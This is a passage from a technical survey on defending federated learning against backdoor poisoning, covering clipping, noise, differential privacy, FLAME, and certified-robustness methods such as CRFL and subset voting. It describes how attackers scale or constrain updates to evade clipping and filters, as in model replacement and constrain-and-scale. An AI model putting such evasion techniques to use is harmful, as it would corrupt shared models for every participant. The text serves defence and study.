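2. It scales down every update that is longer than a bound $S$:

$$\bar{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\|\Delta_k\|_2}\right)$$

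3. It adds the average of the clipped updates to the global model, along with independent Gaussian noise $\xi$ that has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each parameter:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{\Delta}_k + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Clipping shortens an update without changing its direction. If the clipping bound $S$ is 2, the server multiplies every entry of an update of length 20 by 0.1 and leaves an update of length 1.5 unchanged. The server weights all clients equally, so an attacker gains nothing by lying about the size of its dataset.

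### What clipping does to model replacement

After clipping, one client can move the global model by at most $S/K$, and $c$ colluding clients can move it by at most $cS/K$. Suppose there are ten clients and the attacker's backdoored model is at a distance of 2 from the global model. Model replacement requires an update of length 20, because averaging divides it by ten. With $S = 2$, the server clips that update to length 2, and the global model moves only 0.2, a tenth of the way to the backdoored model.

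*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who knows the bound and trains a backdoored model while repeatedly pulling it back to within $S/K$ of the global model. The attacker then multiplies the change by $K$, and the resulting update is still within the bound, so clipping has no effect on it. Fitting the backdoor into a much smaller change is harder, but an attacker who takes part in many rounds can add a little each time, so clipping slows an attack more than it limits the final result.

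Under secure aggregation, clients have to clip their own updates. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which let a client prove cryptographically that its update is within the bound without revealing the update. In 2019 they considered an efficient version an open research problem.

### What noise does to a small planted change

Clipping can leave a planted change of length $S/K$ in the global model, and the noise is supposed to disrupt it. Weak noise can hardly cancel the change directly, because its typical size in any one direction in parameter space is only $\sigma$. With $S = 1$ and $K = 10$, the attacker can plant a change of length 0.1, and noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ typically shifts the model along that direction by about 1% of that length.

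Any effect on the backdoor must come mostly from noise in directions other than that of the planted change, which disturbs the rest of the network until the trigger no longer works reliably. This also harms ordinary accuracy. Honest clients repair that harm in the next round, but only the attacker has a reason to repair the backdoor, so noise should work better against an attacker who appears occasionally than against one who appears in every round.

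### The first tests of weak noise

Sun and colleagues tested both clipping and noise on EMNIST, using digits handwritten by 3,383 people. Each client held one person's digits, about 100 images, and 30 clients trained a small convolutional network in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s, so the trigger was those people's handwriting. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

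Without a defence, the attack depended heavily on the number of attackers and weakened when they made up less than 1% of the clients. With one attacker in every round, or 3.3% of the clients, a bound of 3 on update length stopped most of the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so a bound of 3 rarely shortened them. An operator can record update lengths to look for a similar gap between honest updates and those the attack needs, but Sun and colleagues give no rule for choosing the bound or the noise.

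Combining weak noise with a clipping bound of 5 reduced attack success further, with little loss of accuracy. The amount of noise is unclear because the text gives a variance of 0.025, while the plot's caption gives a standard deviation of 0.025. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.16, roughly six times the caption's figure. The printed clipping formula also omits the division by the number of clients, which implementers have to restore.

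Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found clipping and noise less useful for word prediction. Their attack remained effective when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round (50 out of 1,000). Clipping bounds low enough and noise strong enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did, and the attack still succeeded 25% of the time at a noise level of 0.1. The results may differ partly because honest clients in the EMNIST tests could hold correctly labelled examples of the backdoor inputs, which helped correct the model.

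### Why weak noise does not protect privacy

Clipping and noise come from differential privacy, which limits how much one participant can affect the outcome of training. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private at the level of clients if, for any two groups of clients $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one member and any set $O$ of possible outcomes,

$$P[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

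With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a tiny $\delta$, adding one client can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, and with $\varepsilon = 3$, at most about 20 times.

The guarantee depends on how the noise compares with the most that one client can contribute, $S/K$. Their ratio is the noise multiplier:

$$z = \frac{\sigma}{S/K} = \frac{\sigma K}{S}$$

Useful privacy usually requires a multiplier of around 1, so that the noise along any client's update is about as large as the update's effect on the average. If the noise in the EMNIST tests had a standard deviation of 0.025, the multiplier was $0.025 \times 30/5 = 0.15$. A common formula, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/z$, then gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 32 for a single round at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. This is only a rough figure, because the usual proof of the formula covers values below 1 and the calculation ignores the random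 selection of clients. But $e^{32}$ is about 80 trillion, far too large to limit anything. (If 0.025 was the variance, the multiplier was 0.95, and the noise was not weak at all.)

The privacy loss also grows with every round. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) point out in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* that $r$ rounds with a loss of $\varepsilon$ each can add up to $r\varepsilon$. Private training tracks this total and adds enough noise to keep it within a limit, but training with weak noise has no such limit. In their tests on CIFAR-100 with four clients, a malicious client could tell whether an image was in the other clients' training data 73% of the time without a defence, 70% with weak noise and 58% with noise chosen for privacy. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

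### The size of the noise in a small federation

Noise that is small in each parameter can be large across the whole model. Adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of $d$ parameters produces a noise vector of length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For a model with 11.2 million parameters, about the size of ResNet-18, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 3,347, so a $\sigma$ of 0.001 gives a length of about 3.35.

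The next table shows what client-level privacy requires for this model with $S = 1$ and a noise multiplier of 1. The average update has a length of at most 1 in every row.

| Clients in the round | Noise per parameter | Length of the noise vector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 335 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 33.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.33 |

Whether noise is weak depends on the number of clients as well as on $\sigma$. With ten clients, noise of $\sigma = 0.001$ is a hundred times too weak for privacy, but with 1,000 clients it would be enough for a multiplier of 1.

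A phone company with thousands of clients in each round may be able to tolerate this noise, but ten hospitals training the same model almost certainly can't. Lowering $S$ doesn't help much once most honest updates exceed the bound, because the updates shrink along with the noise. Shrinking the model reduces the noise only slowly. Even with a hundredth of the parameters, the noise in the ten-client case would be more than 33 times as long as the largest possible average update. Averaging over many rounds helps, since honest updates that agree add up faster than random noise does, but every extra round weakens the privacy guarantee. A small federation can still use weak noise against backdoors, but it shouldn't describe the result as differentially private.

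### Local and central differential privacy

Naseri and colleagues tested whether noise strong enough for privacy also stops backdoors. In central differential privacy, the server clips each client's update and adds noise to the average, as in the procedure above. This protects a client's participation, but the clients have to trust the server. In local differential privacy, each client clips the gradients of individual training examples and adds noise at every training step, before sending its update. This protects single records in a client's dataset, so the same value of $\varepsilon$ does not mean the same protection in the two cases.

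On EMNIST there were 2,400 clients, 24 of them in each round, and the attacker changed one pixel to make the model read a digit as 0. On CIFAR-10 there were 100 clients with images of two classes each, ten of them in each round, and the attacker wanted red cars classified as cats. One attacker took part in every round, and training lasted 300 rounds. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy and then attack success, averaged over five runs:

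| Defence | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% / 88% | 84% / 90% |
| Clipping alone, $S = 3$ | about 90% / 7% | not reported |
| Clipping alone, $S = 5$ on EMNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10 | about 90% / 37% | about 84% / 26% |
| The same bounds with weak noise | about 90% / 16% | not stated / 14% |
| Local, $\varepsilon = 3$ and 2.5 | 62% or 69% / 10% | 67% / 10% |
| Local, $\varepsilon = 7.5$ and 7 | 82% / 47% | 79% / 43% |
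| Central, $\varepsilon = 3$ and 2.8 | 78% / 6% | 78% / 8% |
| Central, $\varepsilon = 8$ and 6 | 83% / 38% | 82% / 48% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that local and central differential privacy both stop backdoors better than clipping alone or weak noise, but reduce accuracy somewhat. They give two different accuracies for local privacy on EMNIST at $\varepsilon = 3$. Most of the benefit of central privacy on EMNIST seems to come from clipping. The run with $\varepsilon = 3$ used a clipping bound of 3 and had an attack success rate of 6%. Clipping at 3 without noise had a rate of 7% and kept about 12 points more accuracy. The run with $\varepsilon = 8$ used a bound of 5 and did no better than clipping at 5 alone. Noise did help on CIFAR-10, where central privacy with a bound of 10 reduced attack success to 8%, compared with 26% for clipping alone, and accuracy fell by about six points.

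The privacy levels are doubtful. For CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2.8$, the stated settings are a bound of 10 and a multiplier of 1.4, with ten clients per round. This implies noise of 1.4 per parameter, which is much larger than most of the network's weights, and a model with that much noise could hardly be 78% accurate. The printed algorithm divides by the probability of selecting a client instead of the number of clients, which would make the noise 140 per parameter. The experiments presumably used much less noise. The measurements of attack success may still be sound, but an operator shouldn't copy the formula or assume the same $\varepsilon$.

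Accuracy fell more on some text tasks. In classifying the sentiment of tweets, central privacy at $\varepsilon = 2.2$ reduced attack success from 95% to 15%, but it also reduced accuracy from 80% to 55%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing between positive and negative. On word prediction with Reddit comments, accuracy fell only from 19% to 16%, but the three backdoors still worked 39–50% of the time, down from 78–83%.

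All the defences weakened as the number of attackers grew, which is consistent with the limit of $cS/K$. In a version of the EMNIST test where all 100 clients took part in every round and 50 were malicious, attack success was 47% with clipping at 5 and 42% with weak noise. With only ten attackers, central privacy left attack success at 20% and reduced accuracy from 98% to 82%.

### When malicious clients skip local noise

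The local privacy results in the table are for attackers that add noise like everyone else. An attacker who controls its own device can leave the noise out, and the server can't easily tell. When the attackers left it out and the honest clients added it, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. The honest clients' noise also reduced accuracy from around 96% to 76% on EMNIST with 30 attackers out of 100.

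Naseri and colleagues explain that differential privacy restricts the models a client can reach in training, so a client that ignores it has more influence on the average. It also makes honest updates less accurate and presumably worse at overwriting the backdoor. Local differential privacy is therefore a poor defence against malicious clients, although it can still protect honest clients' privacy. A server that uses it for that purpose should also clip the updates it receives, because an attacker can't opt out of that clipping.

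### FLAME

The noise in these tests had to deal with every malicious update that clipping let through. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, try to remove the most damaging updates first, so that less noise is enough. In each round the server takes these steps:

1. It measures the cosine distance between every pair of client models, which depends on their directions and not their lengths.
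2. It groups the models with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that RKD also uses, and sets the minimum group size to just over half of the clients. It keeps the one group that can be this large and rejects all other models.
3. It measures how far each client's model is from the current global model and sets the clipping bound $S_t$ to the median of these distances. Rejected models count towards the median.
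4. It clips the remaining updates to $S_t$, averages them with equal weights and adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma = \lambda S_t$.

Attackers can't easily manipulate a median bound while most clients are honest, and the bound shrinks automatically as honest updates get shorter during training. In tests on network traffic from smart-home devices, a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy to zero, and a fixed bound of 10 let the attack succeed completely once at least 35% of a malicious client's data contained the backdoor. The disadvantage of a median is that the server shortens many honest updates in every round.

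The factor $\lambda$ was 0.001 for images and word prediction and 0.01 for network traffic. Nguyen and colleagues derive it from $\varepsilon$ values between 395 and 4,191 and call these values standard. Even $\varepsilon = 395$ allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of about $10^{171}$ between neighboring datasets, so these values provide no useful privacy. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that the noise removes backdoors covers only linear models.

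FLAME's noise also doesn't shrink as the number of clients grows. On the traffic model, which has about 507,000 parameters, the noise vector was about seven times as long as the clipping bound, yet accuracy was 99.8%. So a model can tolerate noise several times longer than its updates, though seven is far below the factor of 335 in the ten-client example.

To test whether filtering reduces the noise needed, they used the traffic data with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. Each cell gives accuracy and then attack success:

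| Noise per parameter | Noise alone | Filtering, then noise | Filtering, clipping, then noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 80.5% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| 0.08 | 66.7% / 3.5% | 66.7% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| 0.10 | 54.2% / 0% | 66.1% / 0% | 87.6% / 0% |

Noise alone stopped the attack completely only when accuracy had fallen to about half. With filtering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, but the comparison didn't test filtering and clipping without noise, so it doesn't show that the remaining noise was necessary. In another test, 80 of 200 clients varied the share of poisoned data so that their models would blend in with honest ones. Filtering alone left attack success at 100%, and the full method reduced it to zero, but this doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of clipping. Increasing $\lambda$ lowered attack success in further tests, which is some evidence that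 noise contributes.

The constrain-and-scale attack trains a backdoored model to look normal to a filter. FLAME reduced the attack's success rate to zero on Reddit, CIFAR-10 and the traffic data, with accuracy at most 0.3 points below that of the undefended model. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of the split-trigger attack DBA from 93.8% to 3.2%. For an attack that uses rare images as its trigger, the success rate fell from 42.8% to 4.0%, but model accuracy also fell, from 84.3% to 79.3%. Clipping with stronger noise and no filter also stopped constrain-and-scale on CIFAR-10, but model accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 91.9% with FLAME.

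The filter was much less accurate than these results might suggest. On CIFAR-10, only 24% of the models it rejected were malicious, and 14% of those it kept were. The defense therefore relied on clipping and noise to handle the attackers the filter missed. When Nguyen and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 clients' data very uneven, the filter missed the malicious models, but attack success stayed at zero and the model's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. They measured this in a round when the model had almost finished training, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy a model would lose if the server discarded clients with unusual data in every round.

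The filter can't run under ordinary secure aggregation, so Nguyen and colleagues also built a version in which two servers run the whole procedure on encrypted shares of the models. This version assumes that the servers don't collude.

### Results from 2026

Recent tests are less favourable to weak noise. Hu and colleagues compared it with plain averaging while developing FAROS, their filter. They used 200 clients with non-IID data, 20 in each round. Each cell gives accuracy and then attack success:

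| Dataset and attack | FedAvg | Clipping and weak noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, model replacement | 85.2% / 65.2% | 81.3% / 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10, constrain-and-scale | 87.4% / 13.9% | 79.3% / 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rare images with limited changes | 88.2% / 63.7% | 72.1% / 15.8% |
| EMNIST, model replacement | 99.1% / 95.7% | 98.7% / 9.2% |
| EMNIST, constrain-and-scale | 98.6% / 53.2% | 98.5% / 51.5% |
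| EMNIST, rare images with limited changes | 99.1% / 88.4% | 98.7% / 85.0% |

On EMNIST, the defence worked well against model replacement, which needs a large update, but hardly at all against the two attacks that keep their updates close to normal. This would be expected if clipping provides most of the protection. On CIFAR-10, the defence weakened one of the less conspicuous attacks, but accuracy fell by 16 points. Against constrain-and-scale, accuracy fell and the attack succeeded more often. Hu and colleagues don't state the noise level or the share of attackers, and their text and tables disagree about some of the other defences, so small differences deserve little weight. Still, the earlier finding that weak noise barely reduces accuracy doesn't hold for every task.

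FAROS did not test FLAME. In the SCRUB-FL tests on CIFAR-10, FLAME did far worse than in its own paper's tests, in both accuracy and attack success. The attacks and data differed, and the selection of clients may explain part of the gap. FLAME needs an honest majority in every round, and its own paper's tests show that it fails when more than half of the clients are malicious. When 40 of the 100 clients in the SCRUB-FL tests were malicious, about one round in ten would have had at least 11 attackers among the 20 clients selected. In such a round, the filter can keep the attackers and reject the honest clients. An operator should therefore calculate how often attackers could form a majority, and select more clients in each round if that is too often.

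## Guarantees that noise can give against a backdoor

The results for clipping and noise so far come from tests of particular attacks, and a new attack could do better. If the server adds enough noise for a real differential privacy guarantee, it can calculate a limit on how well any attack by a given number of clients can do. Some of these limits are certificates, or proofs that the model's prediction for one input would have been the same without the attackers.

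### From one attacker to several

Under client-level differential privacy, changing one client can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its former value, plus $\delta$. To cover $k$ malicious clients, swap them for honest ones one at a time and apply this limit at each step. Writing $P_j$ for the probability of the outcome when $j$ clients are malicious, the first two steps give

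$$P_k \le e^{\varepsilon} P_{k-1} + \delta \le e^{\varepsilon}\left(e^{\varepsilon} P_{k-2} + \delta\right) + \delta$$

and after $k$ steps

$$P_k \le e^{k\varepsilon} P_0 + \left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)\delta = e^{k\varepsilon} P_0 + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta$$

The guarantee against several attackers is known as group privacy. Suppose that, with only honest clients, 1% of training runs would produce a model that labels a certain triggered photograph as a bird. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and three attackers, that probability can rise to at most $e^3 \times 1\% \approx 20\%$, plus about $11.1\,\delta$. The extra term is negligible if $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$, but it adds about 3 percentage points if $\delta$ is 0.0029, a value that researchers have used with 200 clients. With five attackers the bound is 148%, so it no longer limits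 the probability.

The same inequality holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, including the attack success rate. If honest training would give an average rate of 1%, three attackers can raise it to at most about 20%. The average is over the randomness of training, so a single run can be worse.

The guarantee holds whatever the attackers send, because the server clips every update to length $S$ and sets the noise in proportion to $S$. An update that an attacker has multiplied by 100 therefore has no more influence than any other update of length $S$. Attackers also influence honest clients, who train on the corrupted global model in later rounds. The guarantee covers this effect too, because each round's limit holds for whatever model the round starts from, and $\varepsilon$ is the total over all rounds. The guarantee doesn't hold if the clients do the clipping, since a malicious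 client can skip it.

The bound also depends on what counts as changing one client. Some definitions count adding or removing a client as one change. Replacing an honest client with a malicious one then takes two changes, so three attackers require $k = 6$ and the bound in the example becomes useless.

After adding noise, the server can refine the model without weakening the guarantee, as long as it uses only its own data. For instance, it could distill the global model on public images. Pruning based on client reports can weaken the guarantee, because it uses the clients' private data again and gives attackers a second way to influence the result. Filtering updates before adding noise can also break the guarantee, because one client's update may affect which other updates the server keeps.

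### Certificates from differential privacy

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turn the inequality into certificates for single predictions. Let $F_A$ be the model's average confidence in its top class for some input, taken over many training runs, and $F_B$ its average confidence in the runner-up. One attacker can lower the first to no less than $e^{-\varepsilon}(F_A - \delta)$ and raise the second to no more than $e^{\varepsilon}F_B + \delta$. The top class therefore stays on top if

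$$F_A > e^{2\varepsilon} F_B + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

Applying group privacy in the same way gives a limit for several attackers. The prediction can't change if $k$ is smaller than

$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1) + \delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1) + \delta}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.63$, $\delta = 0.0029$ and average confidences of 95% and 5%, $K$ is about 2.3, so the certificate covers two attackers. Complete confidence in the top class would raise $K$ only to about 4.5, because $\delta$ stays in the denominator.

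More noise lowers $\varepsilon$, which raises $K$, but it also makes the model less confident, which lowers $K$. Xie and colleagues therefore looked for the $\varepsilon$ that certified the most attackers. Their main tests used two-class tasks, with 200 clients for the image tasks and 805 for tweets.

| Task | $\varepsilon$ that certified the most attackers | Accuracy at about that $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy without noise |
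|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1 | 0.63 | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or bird | 0.15 | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| Tweets, positive or negative | 0.22 | about 55% | 64.3% |

The paper gives the largest certified number of attackers on MNIST as about four in one place and about five, at a lower $\varepsilon$, in another. Only the MNIST model did much better at its best $\varepsilon$ than guessing, which would be right about half the time. To keep the privacy loss this low, training ran for three rounds on MNIST and the tweets and for one round on CIFAR-10, starting from a model already trained on CIFAR-100. A network that needs hundreds of rounds would have a much larger $\varepsilon$ with the same noise.

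A model can keep more of its accuracy if the operator accepts a weaker certificate. The next table shows certified accuracy for the two-class CIFAR-10 task. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate for at least the stated number of attackers. The settings evidently differed from those above, because accuracy was higher at a similar $\varepsilon$.

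| $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 2 attackers | Certified, 3 attackers | Certified, 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88.1% | 17.7% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 87.4% | 28.2% | 4.3% | 0% |
| 0.53 | 86.5% | 37.8% | 11.5% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 85.2% | 48.5% | 21.9% | 0.4% |

The certified figures are far below what the models achieved against real attacks, so either the bound is pessimistic or nobody has found the worst attack yet. When ten attackers used model replacement to plant a backdoor, accuracy fell to 51% under plain FedAvg but stayed between 84% and 87% with private training. Six robust averaging rules did about as well, at 86–88%, but provide no certificate.

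These numbers may also be slightly too high. Xie and colleagues set the noise for a client that can change the sum of updates by $S$ and count each attacker as one change, but replacing an honest update with a malicious one can change the sum by up to $2S$. The certified numbers fell when client data were more uneven, and were relatively small on tasks with ten classes, where the model needed a larger $\varepsilon$ to stay reasonably accurate.

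The server can only estimate the averages $F_A$ and $F_B$ by training the model many times, and Xie and colleagues trained it 1,000 times for most certificates. Every run uses the clients' data again, so the privacy losses add up. At $\varepsilon = 0.63$ per run, 1,000 runs total about 630 by simple addition, which is too large to protect anyone's privacy, although the robustness certificate remains valid. With 70 runs on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.145$ per run, the total was 10.15, and they could still certify robustness against up to about four attackers, but only with 80% confidence. An operator may have to choose between privacy and a reliable certificate, even though both come from the same noise.

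### Certificates for single records

Xie and colleagues also derive certificates from record-level privacy, in which the clients add the noise themselves. The formulas are the same, but $k$ is the number of poisoned training examples instead of malicious clients. On the two-class MNIST task with ten clients, the record-level certificate covered up to about 12 poisoned examples at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4. A client-level certificate at the same $\varepsilon$ covered about five clients, or roughly 1,250 examples by their estimate.

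Record-level certificates also require malicious clients to add their noise honestly. Xie and colleagues consider this realistic because phones often run a training program that the operator supplies. But an attacker who controls the device can change that program to leave out the noise, as the attackers did in some of Naseri and colleagues' tests. A record-level certificate is therefore useful against poisoned data but not against model replacement.

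### CRFL

*CRFL*, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, needs only one training run. It certifies that a prediction would stay the same for any trigger up to a certain size. During training, the server does the following in each round:

1. It averages the clients' updates and adds the result to the global model, as in FedAvg.
2. If the length of the whole parameter vector exceeds a bound $\rho_t$, it scales the vector down to $\rho_t$.
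3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients. In the last round it leaves out the noise.

The server clips the model itself and not the separate updates, so this also works under secure aggregation. At test time it continues as follows:

4. It makes many copies of the final model, 1,000 in the main tests, and adds fresh noise to each.
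5. It runs every copy on the input and counts the votes for each class.
6. It calculates a lower bound $p_A$ on the winner's true share of the vote and an upper bound $p_B$ on the runner-up's, allowing for sampling error. If $p_A$ isn't larger than $p_B$, it gives no answer.
7. Otherwise it returns the winning class and a certified radius, which is the largest trigger size the certificate covers.

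The size of a trigger is the length of the change it makes to an example's features. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning four black pixels white is a change of length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, and shifting four pixels by 0.05 each is a change of length 0.1.

The proof has two halves. The first limits how far apart the noisy final models can be with and without the attack, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second shows that the winner of the vote can't change while this divergence is below $-\log\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)$. For $R$ attackers, the two combine into

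$$\text{radius} = \sqrt{\frac{-\log\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)\sigma_a^2}{2 R L^2 \sum_{i=1}^{R} (p_i \gamma_i \tau_i \eta_i r_i)^2 \prod_{t=a+1}^{T}\left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t) - 1\right)}}$$

Here $a$ is the round of the attack and $T$ is the last round. Attacker $i$ has weight $p_i$ in the average, multiplies its update by $\gamma_i$, and trains locally for $\tau_i$ steps at learning rate $\eta_i$. A share $r_i$ of its examples carries the trigger. $L$ limits how strongly the training gradient responds to a change in the data, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

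In the default MNIST test, one of 20 clients was malicious. It put the trigger on 5% of its examples and multiplied its update by 10. The test used $\tau = 30$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.01$. If the clients have equal weight and the bounds on the votes are 70% and 10%, the radius is about 1.3. The certificate covers the trigger used in the test, which had a length of 0.1, but not a trigger that turns four pixels from black to white. If the attacker multiplies its update by 100, the radius falls to 0.13.

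The certificate has a serious limitation. The server doesn't know how many attackers there are, how much they multiply their updates or how much of their data carries the trigger, so it has to assume these values. If the real attack is stronger than assumed, the certificate fails. Client-level privacy requires an assumption only about the number of attackers.

The theorem also requires the following:

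- All the attackers act together in a single round. They train honestly on clean data before and after it.
- The loss is convex and smooth in the parameters, and the learning rate is small enough.
- The gradient changes by a limited amount when the data change.

Attackers who return in later rounds violate the first requirement. CRFL suggests applying the proof again for each attack, but only sketches this. Neural networks with hidden layers violate the second requirement, so all the experiments used logistic regression, a model with a single layer.

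The product at the end of the formula is meant to reflect how honest training after the attack weakens the backdoor. In theory, the radius grows without limit with more rounds. But in the MNIST test, $\rho_t/\sigma_t$ was at least 200, so every factor was practically 1 and later rounds added nothing to the certificate. With a ratio of 2, the radius would grow about tenfold over 100 rounds. For a model clipped to a length of 3, that ratio requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each of 7,850 parameters, which makes the noise vector about 44 times as long as the model.

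The experiments covered MNIST, EMNIST and a set of loan records. More noise gave larger radii but lower accuracy. Radii shrank with more attackers, larger multipliers and more poisoned data, and grew with more clients. A robust averaging rule that gives outliers less weight made the radii much larger, because it lowers $p_i$. Certified accuracy was similar on clean and triggered test inputs.

However, $L$ in the experiments accounts only for changes to an example's features, not to its label. The attackers also changed the labels, which teaches a model to connect the trigger with the target class. A full certificate against these backdoors would have to include the label changes, which would make the radii smaller.

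*CRFL* presents its certified accuracies only as curves. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) compares CRFL with a newer method, WPCRA, apparently with four attackers among ten clients. CRFL had an accuracy of 70.2% and a certified accuracy of 67.5%, while WPCRA had 73.4% and 73.1%. The comparison also lists negative radii for CRFL, which can't be plain lengths, so the paper's radii shouldn't be compared with those above. Fang and Chen found that CRFL could stop their attack, but only with enough noise to cause a large loss of accuracy.

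### Voting among models trained on different clients

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) gives a certificate without adding noise. The server draws many random subsets of $s$ clients and trains a separate global model on each, using FedAvg or any other method. The models then vote on every input. If most clients are honest and the subsets are small, most models are trained without any malicious clients.

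With $k$ malicious clients among $n$, the share of possible subsets that contain at least one of them is

$$q = 1 - \binom{n-k}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

In the worst case, every affected model switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up. Each switch narrows the gap by two votes, so the prediction can't change if the leading class is ahead by more than a fraction $2q$ of all votes.

The main test used MNIST with all ten digits, 1,000 clients and 500 models trained on ten clients each. With 20 malicious clients, about 18% of subsets contain an attacker, so the leading class has to be ahead by about 37 percentage points for a prediction to be certified. Certified accuracy in this case was 88%. It fell to zero at 61 malicious clients, close to the theoretical maximum of 66 for subsets of ten. On more uneven client data, it was still 83% with ten malicious clients.

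They also tested the method on sensor data from the phones of 30 people, with two people per subset. There are only 435 possible pairs, so they trained a model on every one, and so there was no sampling error. Certified accuracy fell to zero with nine malicious clients.

Cao and colleagues prove that no one can certify a larger number of attackers from the same vote shares without further assumptions about the training method. The certificate applies to neural networks and covers triggers of any size and attackers who act in every round. In the 88% result on MNIST, 2% of clients were malicious, about the same share as in the best private-training result, but the privately trained model had to distinguish only two digits.

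Each model learns from very little of the data, so the vote was less accurate than ordinary FedAvg when nobody attacked. Larger subsets improve accuracy but are more likely to include an attacker.

| Source of the certificate | What it limits | Covers any malicious update | Training runs in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-level privacy | Number of malicious clients | Yes, if the server clips | 1,000 |
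| Record-level privacy | Number of poisoned examples | No | 1,000 |
| CRFL | Size of the trigger, for an assumed attack | No | 1 |
| Voting among separately trained models | Number of malicious clients | Yes | 500 |

### What a certificate leaves out

If there are too many attackers or the trigger is too large, the proof no longer applies. The attack may still fail, as it did with ten attackers on CIFAR-10, but the operator has to rely on tests.

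A certificate also applies to only one input, so a certificate for a photograph of a car doesn't cover a photograph of the same car with a trigger. Xie et al. and Cao et al. measured certified accuracy on clean test images, so their figures don't show how many triggered images would get a certificate, which an operator should measure separately. The operator also needs a rule for inputs that get no certificate, such as sending them to a person or accepting the prediction without a guarantee.

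A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate only proves that honest training would have led to the same answer. If the noise makes the model label a stop sign as a speed limit, that wrong label can be certified. Certified accuracy should therefore be compared with the accuracy of a model trained without noise, as well as the noisy model's.

The certificates for predictions also apply to a vote or an average over many models. If the server sends clients a single model from private training, only the group privacy bound on probabilities still holds. With CRFL, a phone could make the noisy copies itself from one model, but with separately trained models it would need all 500. Voting slows every prediction in either case.

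### Certificates in 2026

Two works from 2026 address some of these gaps for models trained on data in one place. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) jointly limits how many training examples the attacker changes, how far it changes their features and their labels, and how far it changes the test input. The defender trains on random samples of the data with noise added to the features and labels, and also adds noise to the test input. This covers the changed labels that CRFL's experiments left out and the trigger at test time.

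*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) also certifies robustness to combined changes in training and test data. It uses privacy profiles, which describe the noise more exactly than a single $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair because they give a value of $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. The experiments cover MNIST and CIFAR-10, using either private training or a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data.

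A more exact description could also help in federated learning, because group privacy assumes the worst case again for each additional attacker. But a server can't directly use a certificate that counts poisoned examples. Cao and colleagues point out that one malicious client can poison any number of its own examples, and it can also alter its update after training. A federated version would have to treat everything a client sends as a single unit that the attacker controls.

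## Testing a refined model when the trigger is unknown

A certificate covers only certain inputs and attacks, so an operator usually has to judge a refined model by testing it. Researchers can measure attack success before and after refinement because they planted the backdoor and have the trigger. The operator doesn't know the trigger, the target class or even whether anyone attacked.

Clean accuracy is not enough to tell whether a backdoor has been removed. In the MNIST pruning tests, two pruned models were equally accurate on clean data, but the backdoor had almost disappeared from one and still worked every time in the other.

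A server that doesn't know the trigger can still plant a backdoor of its own and check whether refinement removes it, or search the model for patterns that act like a trigger.

### Planting a test backdoor

A server can run the test as follows:

1. It trains a backdoor with a known trigger into a copy of the global model. If the refinement uses the separate client models, the server has to simulate a few clients on its own data and make some of them malicious.
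2. It measures attack success on the copy, which should be high.
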